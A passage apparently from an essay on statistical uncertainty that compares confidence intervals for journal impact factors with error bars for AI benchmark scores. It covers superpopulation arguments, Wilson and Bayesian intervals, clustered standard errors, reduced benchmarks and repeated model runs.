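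Like the *Journal of Statistical Software*, model A owes its position to one result. Without the shop where it made $5,000, its average profit would be $100. The ordinary 95% interval for A runs from about −$120 to $810, even though A never lost money. An interval this wide at least gives readers a reason to distrust the ranking. If the tester had used only the other 19 shops, A's interval would have had zero width, and readers would have had no sign that a $5,000 profit was possible.

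Whether the average is the right measure depends on what the reader wants to know. An owner of many shops would care about total profit, which depends on the mean, so the $5,000 matters. The tester should run more shops to find out how often a result like that occurs. An owner of one shop might reasonably prefer the median, which is $100 for A and about $300 for B. The tester could also average the logarithms of the profits and convert back, which gives about $122 for A. This reduces the influence of the largest result, but it doesn't work if a shop breaks even or loses money.

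The tester could also turn profit into a right-or-wrong item by counting the shops that make at least $200. Model A would then score 5% and model B 100%. The standard deviation would again be at most 0.5, but a profit of $201 would count the same as one of $5,000.

Costs and durations have the same problem, because a model that gets stuck in a loop can use hundreds of times as much money and time as usual on one task. Testers can limit this by stopping each run after a fixed time $T$. Every duration then lies between 0 and $T$, so the standard deviation is at most $T/2$. With a ten-hour limit, that maximum is five hours, which is little help if most tasks take a few minutes. The limit also makes the average duration too low whenever a stopped run would have finished later.

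## What population an interval refers to

Clarivate's example journal has a journal impact factor (JIF) of 4.735, and its interval of 4.24 to 5.23 is calculated as if the journal's 1,015 papers were a random sample from a larger population. A reader could object that there is no larger population. Clarivate counts all the papers and indexed citations for the period, so the JIF comes from a census. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (Williams and Bornmann, 2016) illustrates the objection with an election, where an opinion poll has a margin of error but nobody needs to estimate the winner once officials have counted the votes.

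Survey statisticians have a formula that makes the objection precise. If someone draws $n$ papers at random from a finite set of $N$, the standard error of their mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}}$$

Suppose again that the standard deviation is 8 citations per paper. A random sample of 250 of the 1,015 papers would give a standard error of 0.44. With all 1,015 papers, the last factor is zero, so the standard error is zero too. The earlier figure of 0.25 came from the ordinary formula, which omits this factor because it treats $N$ as infinite. An interval for the JIF therefore needs an argument that the 1,015 papers represent a larger set. Statisticians call this larger, partly imagined set a *superpopulation*.

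### An underlying citation rate

Greenwood answered the census objection in a 2007 study of how reliably the JIF ranks journals in experimental medicine. Greenwood argued that people who quote the JIF as a performance indicator are using it to measure the underlying rate at which a journal's articles attract citations. That rate is unknown, and the recorded citations only estimate it.

This fairly describes how people use the figure. An author choosing where to submit a paper has no special interest in what the journal published in 2023. But the reply does not specify what the underlying rate is, or which kinds of luck make the recorded figure differ from it.

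Greenwood's own model treats a journal's total citations as a Poisson count, the standard description of events that happen independently at a steady rate. The variance of such a count equals its mean. For Clarivate's example journal, with 4,806 citations, the standard error would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{4806}}{1015} \approx 0.07$$

The Poisson figure is less than a third of 0.25. It allows for luck in how many citations a fixed set of papers receives, while the larger figure also allows for the possibility that the journal could have published different papers. Greenwood did not collect citation counts for each of the 19,393 articles in the field, and noted that including the variation between articles would widen the intervals.

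### Future papers and imagined repetitions

Williams and Bornmann give two reasons for treating a research institution's complete records as a sample, and both apply equally to journals. The first is that the records belong to a larger population that includes future cases. They take this from the statistician Gelman's *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population* (2009) and trace it back to Deming and Stephan, who wrote in 1941 that as a basis for generalisation "a census is only a sample".

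The ordinary interval doesn't measure the uncertainty of a forecast. Gelman points out that for predictions about future cases, the relevant uncertainty comes from year-to-year variation. The spread of citations within one set of papers reveals little about that variation, because a new editor or a fading research topic can move all of next year's papers in the same direction. If such changes typically moved a journal's JIF by 0.6 a year, a forecast would be wrong by about that much even if the journal had a million papers and a standard error close to zero. Past JIFs offer some evidence about the size of these changes but probably understate it, because successive JIFs share papers. For example, the JIFs for 2025 and 2026 both include everything the journal published in 2024.

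Williams and Bornmann find their other reason more compelling, which is that the records can be treated as one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently. A set of 100 coin tosses is only a sample of all possible tosses. Similarly, a paper might have collected more citations if it had appeared in a different issue, or if somebody had casually mentioned it to the right person.

Waltman (2016), in *Conceptual difficulties in the use of statistical inference in citation analysis*, objects that an imagined repetition has no definite meaning until someone decides what can change in it. A paper might have different readers or referees, appear in another journal or address another topic, or a whole research community might lose interest in its subject. Waltman argues that there is no objective way to decide which of these changes count as chance. The example journal's standard error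 is 0.07 if its papers are held fixed and 0.25 if they can change too.

Waltman also argues that Williams and Bornmann's model doesn't match the kind of randomness they use to justify it. Their examples concern luck in the citations that a given paper receives, but their model gives all of an institution's papers the same chance of being highly cited, which makes more sense as a description of luck in which papers the institution produces.

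Claveau (2016), in *There should not be any mystery*, agrees that nobody can separate the random causes of citations from the others, but argues that separating them is unnecessary. The speed and angle of a toss may fully determine how a coin lands, but probability is still the best way to describe the result because nobody knows them well enough to predict it. Claveau treats citation records as the output of a *data-generating process*, and the aim of inference is to learn about that process. Haunschild and Bornmann (2017), in *Field- and time-normalization of data with many zeros*, later used this argument to justify confidence intervals in a study of nearly 4.5 million Web of Science papers.

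Claveau's argument explains the randomness, but the analyst still has to choose a process. For a journal, a sensible choice is the journal as it currently operates, with its present editors, referees and reputation among authors. The interval would then refer to the average citations of the papers the journal tends to publish under these conditions, which is close to what Greenwood thought readers wanted to know.

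The interval would also assume that the papers are independent draws from the process, which is doubtful. A special issue or a burst of work on one disease can raise the citations of many papers together. The journal then has fewer independent observations than papers, so the ordinary interval is too narrow.

### The case against inference

Schneider (2013), in *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments*, rejects superpopulations for this kind of data. The mathematics behind a standard error assumes random sampling, and nobody sampled the papers. In a review of sampling designs, Hirschauer, Gruener and colleagues likewise call strict requirements on data collection indispensable for significance tests. Schneider finds the usual definition of a superpopulation circular, because it defines the superpopulation as whatever population the data would have come from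 if they had been a random sample. Nobody can rerun a researcher's career to see how else it might have gone. Schneider accepts imaginary populations when a real and well-defined random process produces them, as in radioactive decay, but doubts that citation is such a process.

The charge of circularity is fair when an analyst never specifies a process. It is weaker for a journal than for a career, because the journal will publish more papers, chosen in much the same way. Economists face the same question about complete data and haven't settled it. On the website of the textbook Mostly Harmless Econometrics, a reader asked how to interpret standard errors for an entire population and was told, "No single answer, I'd say."

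Schneider mainly criticizes the significance test, which turns a difference into a yes-or-no verdict. One example is Schubert and Glänzel's 1983 comparison of two journals' impact factors. Their test statistic was 1.98, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so they concluded that the journals differed significantly. Schneider calculates that the difference was only about 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by a common rule of thumb, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.48. The interval just includes zero and the test just excludes it, so the verdict depended on a minor detail of the calculation. Schneider prefers intervals to tests for this reason, but warns that intervals require the same assumption of randomness.

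Waltman accepts statistical inference about citations only if analysts acknowledge that their idea of randomness is subjective, state which kind they mean, and use a model that matches it. Few papers do this. Waltman concludes that the usefulness of inference in this field is "highly questionable" and prefers descriptive statistics, perhaps with *stability intervals* like those in the Leiden Ranking of universities.

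An analyst can compute a stability interval with the *bootstrap*. For the example journal, the analyst draws 1,015 papers from its own 1,015 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then takes their mean citation count. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The result would be close to the ordinary interval of 4.24 to 5.23, because both depend on the same spread of citation counts. But a stability interval shows only how much the JIF depends on particular papers, so readers can use it without assuming a superpopulation. Even on Waltman's view, Clarivate could therefore print a range beside each JIF, provided that it explains what the range measures.

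The census objection holds for some questions. A librarian who wants to know which of two journals had more citations per paper in 2025 can find out from Clarivate's counts, barring errors in the records. Those counts don't establish which journal tends to publish more citable work.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

AI evaluators face the same choice of population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives error bars for benchmark scores by treating the questions as draws from an unseen superpopulation. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the choice explicit in its report AI 800-3, which distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its expected score over the wider population of similar items. A leaderboard percentage can estimate either.

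The two need different intervals because a model's score on a fixed test varies for only one reason, which is that the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these chances. For right-or-wrong items, the variance of a single score then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

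The mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ measures how inconsistently the model answers the same item, and the variance of $p_i$ measures how much the items differ in difficulty. An interval for benchmark accuracy needs to account only for the inconsistency, since the items stay the same. An interval for generalized accuracy also has to account for the differences between items, because another set could have been easier or harder.

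Take a 100-item test on which a model always gets 60 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%. The inconsistency is 0.05 and the variance between items is 0.16, which add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 4.6 for generalized accuracy. The same calculation for a journal follows a similar pattern:

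| What could have been different | Standard error of the example JIF (4.735) | Standard error of the example test score (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Citations to the same papers, or answers to the same items | 0.07 | 2.2 points |
| The papers or items as well | 0.25 | 4.6 points |

If a model always gave the same answers, one run would measure its accuracy on the benchmark exactly. The census objection would then apply to the benchmark just as it applies to the JIF.

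NIST compared methods for computing these intervals, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The ordinary standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

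Suppose two models that never change their answers take a 100-item test, and A gets 72 right while B gets 68. A is certainly better on this test. But they disagree on only 24 items, of which A gets 14 right and B gets 10. If new items on which they disagreed were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that A would also score higher on a different set of questions.

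### What a mixed model adds

NIST recommends considering a third method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, each AI model $m$ has an ability $a_m$ and each item $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and together they determine the odds of a right answer:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = a_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

An AI model with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. The right-hand expression is the assumption that difficulties follow a bell curve. Averaging the chance of success over that curve gives an estimate of generalized accuracy.

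On GPQA Diamond, this method gave estimates similar to those from plain averages, with narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

The method can also separate inconsistency on individual questions from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. If a single model showed this pattern and both tasks had the same number of questions, its benchmark accuracy would be more certain on the table task, even though the ordinary standard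 errors would be the same.

The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. For example, a single bell curve would describe the items' difficulties badly if most items were trivial and the rest nearly impossible. NIST says its intervals are reliable when the model is well specified, and that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. In the study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two analyses compared the factual correctness of GPT-5.2's comments with that of the top-rated human reviewer's comments. The first averaged the comments on each paper and gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the reviewers were equal. The second, a mixed model of the individual comments,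 gave a p-value below 0.001. The study attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power. But the model lets only the overall level of correctness vary by paper, and treats the gap between reviewers, measured in log odds, as the same for every paper. If the gap varies, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence.

### How testers choose their items

Most sets of benchmark items are not random samples, and no formula can make them so. AIME 2026 contains all 30 problems from that year's exam, so it is as much a census as the JIF. The natural superpopulation is the set of problems that the same organisers might have written instead. But the organisers don't choose problems at random, and each exam paper runs roughly from easier problems to harder ones. Keeping the mix of difficulty steady makes the exams more alike than random draws would be, so the ordinary interval may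 be somewhat too wide for predicting a score on another exam.

Other testers filter their questions. GPQA Diamond keeps questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, excludes submissions that leading models of the time could answer.

Keeping only the questions that one model fails can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose that models A and B each get half of a large pool of questions right, that their successes are unrelated, and that neither ever changes its answers. If the testers discard every question that A gets right, A scores 0% on the rest and B scores about 50%. An interval would correctly show that B is better on questions that A fails, but few readers would care about that population. If A instead had a 50% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, it would score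 about 50% on the remaining questions in the next run.

Training can also make the published items unrepresentative. A model that has seen the questions in training may do much better on them than on similar questions it has not seen, and the interval does not reflect this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme announced in July 2026 that uses hidden test data for this reason.

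Some tests do have a real superpopulation. If a program writes arithmetic problems by choosing numbers at random, the process is well defined enough to meet Schneider's standard. If a company draws 300 questions at random from 50,000 that its customers have sent in, its interval refers to those 50,000 questions.

For other benchmarks, the interval is usually best read as the minimum uncertainty in a score. Schneider quotes the statistician David Freedman, who suggested reading the standard error of a convenience sample as the error that would remain if the sample had been random. Even that minimum depends on what the tester holds fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that rewording the prompt or changing the AI model that grades the answers can shift scores enough to reverse a ranking, and that standard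 intervals leave out this variation.

### Which leaderboard claims need the wider population

Some machine-learning researchers doubt that error bars help. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, Jessica Hullman (2025) mentions one who called the push for them "a weird obsession with statistics". A commenter on the post asked why anyone would test whether two models perform identically, since "We already know they are different." The commenter added that error bars give a false appearance of rigour when the larger problem is that a benchmark doesn't match a user's own work.

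These are good arguments against significance tests, and they resemble Schneider's. They are less convincing against intervals, which show how large a difference might be and whether its direction is clear. Another participant replied that papers routinely present a new method as better in general after testing it in only a few settings. Such a broad claim needs evidence beyond the test items.

| Claim | What could have been different | Interval needed |
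|---|---|---|
| A got more of these problems right than B in this run | Nothing | None |
| A would beat B if they took this test again | The answers | Benchmark accuracy |
| A is better than B at competition mathematics | The answers and the problems | Generalized accuracy |
| A will do better than B on our company's invoices | The answers and the kind of task | None from this test is enough |

Sometimes a tester only wants to know a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. For example, a developer who runs the same 500 checks before and after each update mainly needs to know whether the new version does worse on those checks. Similarly, whether a model has solved a famous open problem doesn't depend on its success rate on similar problems.

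Leaderboard readers usually want to know which model is better at mathematics, coding or science, and those claims need an interval for generalized accuracy. A buyer with a specific job in mind needs data from a different population. If the company with invoices tested a model on 100 of them, drawn at random, and marked each answer right or wrong, the standard error would be at most 5 percentage points. A test with thousands of competition problems would have a much smaller standard error, but it would measure accuracy on a different kind of task.

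## Error bars for a benchmark with few items

For generalized accuracy, the usual 95% interval around a score of $p$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong items is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The usual formula for error bars works well with thousands of items but can fail badly with 30. Other formulas fix this without any drawback. Items that share a source are a harder problem, because they can make a large test only about as informative as a much smaller one.

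### From item scores to an interval

For the earlier model with 24 right answers out of 30, the usual interval is 65.7% to 94.3%. If a model gets all 30 right, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 95% would get all 30 right about 21% of the time. Student's t-distribution, a common remedy for small samples, replaces 1.96 with 2.045 here, which makes no difference when the standard error is zero. For scores just below the top, the interval can extend past 100%. With 27 right answers, it runs from 79.3% to 100.7%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem AIME exam.

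The trouble comes from computing the standard error as if the observed score were the true rate. E. B. Wilson published a better method in 1927. It goes through the possible true rates $\theta$, works out the standard error that the test would have at each one, and keeps the rates that satisfy

$$|p-\theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 30 items, a true rate of 62.7% only just qualifies. The standard error at that rate is 8.8 points, and 1.96 times 8.8 is 17.3, exactly the distance to 80%. At the other end, the last rate to qualify is 90.5%, where the standard error is only 5.4 points. The Wilson interval is therefore 62.7% to 90.5%, and it extends further below the score than above it. Solving the inequality gives a formula for both ends, with $z = 1.96$:

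$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+3.84)$. With 30 items that is 88.6%.

A Bayesian method gives similar results. The tester starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the answers. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and its middle 95% is the interval. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

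| Method | 24 out of 30 | 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 65.7% to 94.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Beta (Bayesian) | 62.5% to 90.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4% to 92.3% | 88.4% to 100% |

The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, so its intervals are usually wider than necessary. None of the three alternatives can be used for a small journal's impact factor, because they work only for right-or-wrong scores.

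### How often the intervals contain the true rate

For their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even on the smaller tests.

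These figures are averages over all true rates, and the usual interval does much worse near the top of the scale, where leading models often score. For a model with a true rate of 95% on a 30-item test, the binomial distribution shows that the usual interval contains the true rate 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval. The usual interval misses mainly because it has zero width whenever the model gets every item right.

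The bootstrap's intervals also fell well short of their stated coverage on small tests, even though Bowyer and colleagues redrew each set of answers 10,000 times. Redrawing only repeats answers already in the data. If all 30 answers on a test are right, they are all right in every redraw, so this interval has zero width too. Miller also advises against the bootstrap for simple averages, but his reason is that the usual formula is adequate when there are many questions.

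The main simulation somewhat favored the Beta method because it drew true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates mostly from the high, middle or low part of the scale, the Beta intervals tended to be too wide, though less so as the number of items grew. Wilson's method is the easier choice for a public leaderboard because it needs no starting assumption about plausible rates.

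Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage of the usual interval "fairly catastrophic". That seems too strong for a test with 100 items, where the interval misses the true rate about one time in 13 instead of one time in 20. For a score of 80 out of 100, the usual interval is 72.2% to 87.8% and Wilson's is 71.1% to 86.7%. Wilson's formula moves each end by about a point. A leaderboard that prints only "80%" omits an uncertainty of about eight points in each direction, so adding either interval would help much more than switching between them. The formula matters most when a test has only a few dozen items or a score is close to 0% or 100%.

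### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or the same problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all the questions about it wrong.

Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences. If $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the mean score, then

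$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j}$$

The extra term is a sum over every pair of questions in the same group. A pair adds to the total if both scores are above the mean or both are below it, and subtracts from it otherwise. If scores within a group are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. But if a model always gets all ten questions about a passage right or all ten wrong, 100 such questions give only ten independent observations, and the standard error is about 3.2 times what the ordinary formula gives.

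Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three tests. The last column below shows roughly how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,000 |
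| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less certain. Readers can't tell this from the score and the number of questions alone, so Miller suggests that testers also report the number of groups the questions fall into. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals without adjusting for this grouping, and Miller thinks the intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow.

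The clustered formula needs many groups to work well. In simulations of small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals also had poor coverage. The only method that performed well at every test size was a Bayesian one in which each group has its own success rate, varying around the tested model's overall rate.

### Planning by the number of sources

Someone building a 100-problem test also has to decide how many sources to take the problems from, and that choice affects how much the scores vary. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. A small open model attempted the problems, and Qiu drew 1,000 different 100-problem tests from the pool for each design. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different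 template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

The ordinary interval did not reflect this. It was about 13.5 points wide in both designs, but it contained the model's score on the full pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with 10.

A standard formula from survey sampling predicts how much wider the interval should be. With $m$ items from each source, the factor is

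$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in item results that comes from differences between sources. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 from a pilot on other questions, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten problems per template. Multiplying the interval's width by this factor raised coverage to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself reached only 85%, because ten templates reveal too little about how much templates differ. At this value of $\rho$, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. The money would be better spent on new templates.

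The measured standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.52, not 2.8. The 100-template tests used a large share of a limited pool, which made them unusually precise, just as a census has no sampling error because it covers the whole population. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49.

Grouping has a milder effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories, where $\rho$ is only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two repositories give about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. Qiu found that the published results of as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new system.

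The correction has limits. The mathematics results come from one small model, and $\rho$ varies between models. The correction also worked poorly for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and coverage there reached only 76% with ten templates.

A tester usually knows which template or repository an item came from, but Clarivate would have to guess which of a journal's papers were cited because of the same burst of interest.

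### Estimating a large benchmark from 100 chosen items

Some testers want fewer items because running thousands of them on every new model is expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, to within about two points on average.

They started with the question-by-question results of 395 models, using most of the models to choose the questions and the rest to check the estimates. They used a statistical model to describe each question by its difficulty and the abilities it required. They then sorted similar questions into 100 groups and picked the most typical question from each. A new model answered only those 100, and each answer counted in proportion to the size of its group. They adjusted the score using predictions of how the new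 model would do on the remaining questions.

With 100 questions drawn at random, a model's score of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points and be off by about 3.2 points on average. Reducing that average error to 2 points would take about 250 random questions, so careful selection saved a good deal of testing.

Later results were less consistent. *MINCE* (2026), which presents a competing method, found that the tinyBenchmarks estimates for MMLU were off by 0.1 to 17.0 points, depending on the model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per model. When the new models resembled the old ones, a simple method beat most of the others. It draws the items at random, then uses the earlier models' results to fit a regression that predicts the full score. It cut the average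 error by 37% compared with taking the mean of the random items, while the best tinyBenchmarks method cut it by 30%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage mostly disappeared when the new models were stronger than the old ones, with most methods doing no better than the plain mean of a random sample. One exception also starts from a random sample and uses it to correct the errors in its own predictions, but its gains were modest. Poor performance on stronger models is a serious weakness for a leaderboard, whose readers care most about models that are better than any before them.

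In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that track the full score without duplicating one another. Their errors are smaller than those of earlier methods, except when they have results from very few previous models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces a method that can use stored answers from earlier models even when those models answered different questions. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on the subject and conclude that no reduction in size is safe for every benchmark. They list transfer to newer models as an open challenge.

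How many tasks can be cut from a benchmark also depends on the decision being made. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks are needed to reach the same verdicts as the full benchmark on which of two systems is better. The replay allowed few wrong verdicts and left at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

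All these methods try to reproduce the score on a fixed list of items, so we can't judge from their accuracy how a model would do on new ones. Suppose that 20 chosen items perfectly predict a score of 80% on a 100-item exam. As an estimate of the score on other exams of the same kind, that 80% still has a standard error of 4 points, because the full exam would have had the same error. If the prediction is typically off by 2 points, the combined error is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}$, or about 4.5 points. For MMLU, the full test has a standard error of only about 0.3 points at 80% if its questions are independent, so nearly all of the error comes from using the subset. A tester can't use these methods on entirely new questions at first, because no earlier model has answered them.

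The 2% figure from tinyBenchmarks applies only to chosen and weighted questions. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) cites it to justify testing on 280 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, but those were drawn at random within 14 categories. For 280 random questions, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of up to 3 points. That may be good enough for the paper's purpose, but the evidence for it is the formula, not tinyBenchmarks. Nor does the ordinary formula apply to 100 chosen questions, because they are not a random sample.

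### What current item counts imply

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which compares 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, notes that most scores for leading models come from their developers. When a developer gives only a percentage, a reader can look up the number of items and compute a Wilson interval. The table gives these intervals for eight tests of advanced abilities, assuming independent items and one attempt at each. The item counts for FrontierMath and MLE-bench date from 2025.

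| Test | Items | Wilson interval for a score of 80% | Lower end for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 30 | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 40 | 65.2% to 89.5% | 91.2% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | 69.6% to 87.5% | 95.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 73.9% to 85.0% | 98.1% |
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | about 300 | 75.1% to 84.1% | 98.7% |
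| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 76.3% to 83.3% | 99.2% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 77.4% to 82.4% | 99.6% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 78.5% to 81.4% | 99.9% |

Even with 500 items, the range is seven points wide. A tester would need about 6,100 independent items to know a score of 80% to within one point in either direction.

Comparing two models on the same questions can take fewer items than this suggests. In Miller's example, which uses plausible but invented figures, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points needs about 969 independent questions. Of the eight tests in the table, only HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience have that many.

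Some of these intervals would be wider if they accounted for items that share a source. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, which matters if a reader wants to know how a model would do on software projects in general. With Qiu's estimate of $\rho$ and the tasks split evenly among the repositories, the interval for a score of 80% would grow from about 3.5 points on each side to 5.5. The real split is uneven, which would widen the interval further.

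## Repeated answers, shared items and new items

A defender of benchmark scores might reject the comparison with the journal impact factor (JIF), because a tester can run a model again the same day, while nobody can repeat a year of citations. If testers can resample a benchmark, anyone who doubts a score can check it, so a missing confidence interval might matter less on a leaderboard than in Clarivate's JIF tables.

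People use "resampling" for three different things. The bootstrap draws again from results the analyst already has. *Repeated answers* come from running the same model several times on the same items. *New items* are questions that a tester produces by the same procedure as the originals.

### The bootstrap works for journals too

An analyst can bootstrap a journal's papers as easily as a model's item scores. *Estimating the accuracies of journal impact factor through bootstrap* (Chen, Jen and Wu, 2014) does this for the JIFs of science education journals. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (König, Stern and Tol, 2022) does it for the recursive impact factors of 319 economics journals. A recursive impact factor gives more weight to citations from highly cited journals. Changing one journal's papers therefore changes the weights of the others, so no simple formula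 gives the standard error.

König and colleagues counted the 2019 citations to each of the 88,928 articles that these journals had published from 2014 to 2018. They then redrew the articles 1,000 times, keeping the same number for each journal, and recomputed every impact factor each time. This gave intervals for the impact factors and the journals' ranks. They object that an earlier method, which shuffled references between whole journals instead of redrawing articles, misses the variation within journals. In their data, the journal an article appeared in explained only 16% of the variation in citations. In a 2022 blog post about the paper, Stern wrote that impact factors should always come with confidence intervals.

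The bootstrap therefore marks no difference between journals and benchmarks, and it adds no data in either case.

### More answers to the same items

Repeated answers do add data, but journals have no equivalent, because a publisher can't release the same papers again to readers who have forgotten them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that most experiments outside AI also lack repeated answers, because people remember questions they have already seen and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again.

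How much repeated answers help depends on how much of a score's variance comes from inconsistent answers and how much from differences between items. With $p_i$ again as the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, $n$ items and $K$ answers to each, Miller's split of the variance gives this standard error for generalized accuracy:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance of } p_i + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)}$$

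More answers reduce only the part that $K$ divides. In Miller's example, the items' values of $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of $p_i$ is then 1/12, and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1/6. For a test with 30 items, this gives:

| Answers per item | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 480 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.3 |

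However many times the test is repeated, the error never falls below 5.3 points, because the test still has only 30 problems. A single answer to each of 90 different problems would give the same precision. Sixteen runs through the 30 problems take 480 answers but are no more precise than one run through 80 problems.

Repeated answers are much more useful for estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own items, because the variance of $p_i$ drops out of the formula. Sixteen runs reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

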